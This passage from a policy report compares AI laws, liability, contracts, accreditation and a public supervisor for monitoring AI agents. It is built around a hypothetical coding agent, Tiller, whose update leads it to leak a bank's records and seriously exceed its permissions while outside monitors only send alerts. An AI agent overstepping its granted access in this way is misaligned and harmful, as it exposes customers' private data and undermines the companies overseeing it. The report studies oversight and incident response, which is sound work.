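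The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps to decide who gets a job or a loan, start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers will then have to monitor these systems after selling them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. Customers will have to monitor the systems in use and warn the provider of problems. A coding agent like Tiller would probably not count as high-risk.

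In the United States, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits aren't required until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether state laws are diverging. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)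 describes a common template in all three laws. The incident-reporting rules do follow a common template, with the same gaps in each state.

Under the engrossed Illinois text, the auditor can see unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The audit covers the developer's safety policy, including its plans for responding to incidents, and whether the developer follows it. The text doesn't require the auditor to test the model or examine monitors that customers have bought from someone else.

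California's newest laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the evaluators themselves. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the necessary steps, so companies can't yet rely on such a designation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a June version of the bill, under which these organisations would have judged whether a system needed continued monitoring after release. That version would have linked the evaluators' work to monitoring without regulating the monitors.

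At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the voluntary testing programme under Executive Order 14409 applies to models before release. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers both monitoring and outside evaluation, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

| Law or agreement | When it applies | Outside evaluators | Monitoring and incidents |
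|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Since August 2025 | Required of developers that sign the code, with exceptions | Developer reports serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Outside assessment of some systems before sale | Provider and customer monitor; provider reports |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developer discloses their involvement | Developer reports critical incidents |
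| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; SB 813 scheme due by 2028 | Designation and registration | No duty for monitoring vendors |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No duty to hire an auditor | Developer reports critical incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit | Developer reports critical incidents; the public may |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Companies promise to use one | Companies promise to monitor their own systems |

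None of these would set a minimum standard for the vendor's monitor or require the vendor to report what it saw on Friday. Lawmakers have concentrated on developers, which makes sense while developers hold most of the information but less sense once an independent company can see a failure before the developer does.

### Who pays if nobody stops it

The bank first has to pay to investigate the leak, notify its customers and perhaps compensate them, at a total cost of $5 million in this example. It could then try to recover the money from the vendor or from Tiller's developer.

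The bank's claim against the vendor is weak, because the vendor promised an alert and sent one. Its claim against the developer is stronger if version 3.3 was defective, but the contract probably limits what the bank can recover. If the limit is one year's fees and the bank pays $100,000 a year, it gets back at most 2% of its loss. Such limits were central to the dispute after the CrowdStrike failure. Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited any liability to less than $10 million.

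The people whose records leaked never signed these contracts. In Europe they can claim compensation under the GDPR if they show that they suffered harm. The new Illinois act gives them no right to sue for violations, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the money goes to a state fund. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. A penalty that size is more likely to make the developer file its reports than pay for thorough testing.

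An early version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer whose model held a certificate a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. An injured person would have had to overcome that presumption to win. This would have given developers a strong reason to let evaluators in, but it could also have protected Tiller's developer on Friday with a certificate earned for version 3.2. The CalMatters summary of the final law does not mention the presumption. If a state revives the idea, the certificate should cover only the version and settings that the evaluator examined.

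Suppose the vendor notices the pattern at 7:30, tells nobody except the bank, and 40 more companies suffer leaks over the weekend. It seems fair to hold the vendor partly responsible, because a phone call would have taken almost no effort. But a rule that makes vendors liable for patterns they have noticed gives them a reason to avoid comparing customers' data at all. A better rule would protect a vendor that promptly shares a limited warning in good faith, and remove the protection if it delays or withholds the warning. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safe harbour for auditors and safety researchers, on the condition that they follow established good practice.

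Insurance could pay the bank sooner than a lawsuit would, if the bank's policy covers losses caused by an AI agent. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly what insurers may exclude. An insurer that covered Tiller would have its own reason to ask whether the bank had let the monitor block actions or only send alerts.

### Private contracts

The companies involved could arrange all of this themselves by contract. The best argument for contracts is that they can work immediately, without waiting for 2028, and can fit each customer's needs, so the hospital could choose different rules from the bank. A one-page contract could let the vendor share the short record with Tiller's developer, give both companies a phone number that someone answers at night, and specify who may suspend Tiller at the hospital.

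But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If the bank refuses to let the vendor share anything, the vendor's other customers get no warning, and the people in the bank's records have no say. Developers can also dictate terms, as OpenAI's agreements with its assessors showed. Standard clauses would help. Without them, a vendor with 200 customers that use agents from five developers might have to negotiate up to 1,000 combinations.

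### Accredited private bodies

A state or an industry body could accredit evaluators, as California plans to, and extend the scheme to monitoring vendors. An accredited vendor would have to pass an outside test of its monitor, use a common format for incident records and keep its customers' data secure. A vendor that hid a failure could lose its accreditation and perhaps most of its business.

This approach usefully draws on private expertise while giving customers some protection from bad work. The bank can't easily judge a monitor, but it can check whether a vendor has a certificate. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They describe four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check that relies on the developer's word from one that could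 rule out serious deception. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet.

Accreditation can also give false comfort. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are at an early stage, and that outside auditors may lack access to critical data. A scheme started too soon might mostly certify that a company had filled in the right forms. Accreditation also works over months, so it might make the vendor more careful before Friday, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop Tiller that evening.

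### A public supervisor

A public supervisor could receive both test results from evaluators and incident records from monitors. The case for one is strongest if the insurer, the hospital and the bank use three different monitoring vendors, each with 200 customers. Each vendor sees a single alarm, which would happen by chance on 18% of evenings and hardly justifies calling the developer. The supervisor would see all three alarms, and across 600 customers, three or more would occur by chance on only about one evening in 43. This is weaker evidence than three alarms at one vendor, but it is enough to start an inquiry.

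The supervisor could then look up the test results. If evaluators had found that version 3.2 ignored stray passwords in 10,000 runs, and nobody had tested version 3.3, the supervisor would have good reason to suspect the update. Neither monitoring vendors nor evaluators would normally have both the alarms and the test results.

Even some developers want a supervisor that can intervene. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compares AI models to aircraft and wants public authorities to be able to block or reverse a release. The EU AI Office is the nearest existing example. It receives evaluation results and incident reports for the most capable models, but it doesn't routinely receive alarms from customers' monitors. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one of these models.

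The main weakness is that the supervisor may be unable to do the job. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding and that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. In the United States, a supervisor as short of money and leadership as the government's testing centre could collect alarms for months without acting on them, and the White House might press it to ignore an awkward one. An attacker who gained access to its database would also learn which companies' agents were failing.

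These designs can work together. In the Friday case, contracts and a supervisor would help the most. Contracts would let the vendor block actions, call the developer and hand over a record without customer text. The law could require vendors to send the same record to the supervisor within 24 hours whenever an agent seriously exceeded its permissions, even if a monitor stopped it in time. The supervisor would need staff on duty at weekends, but would need to see the bank's or the hospital's data only if it opened an investigation. Accreditation would become more useful once evaluators agreed on how to test a monitor.
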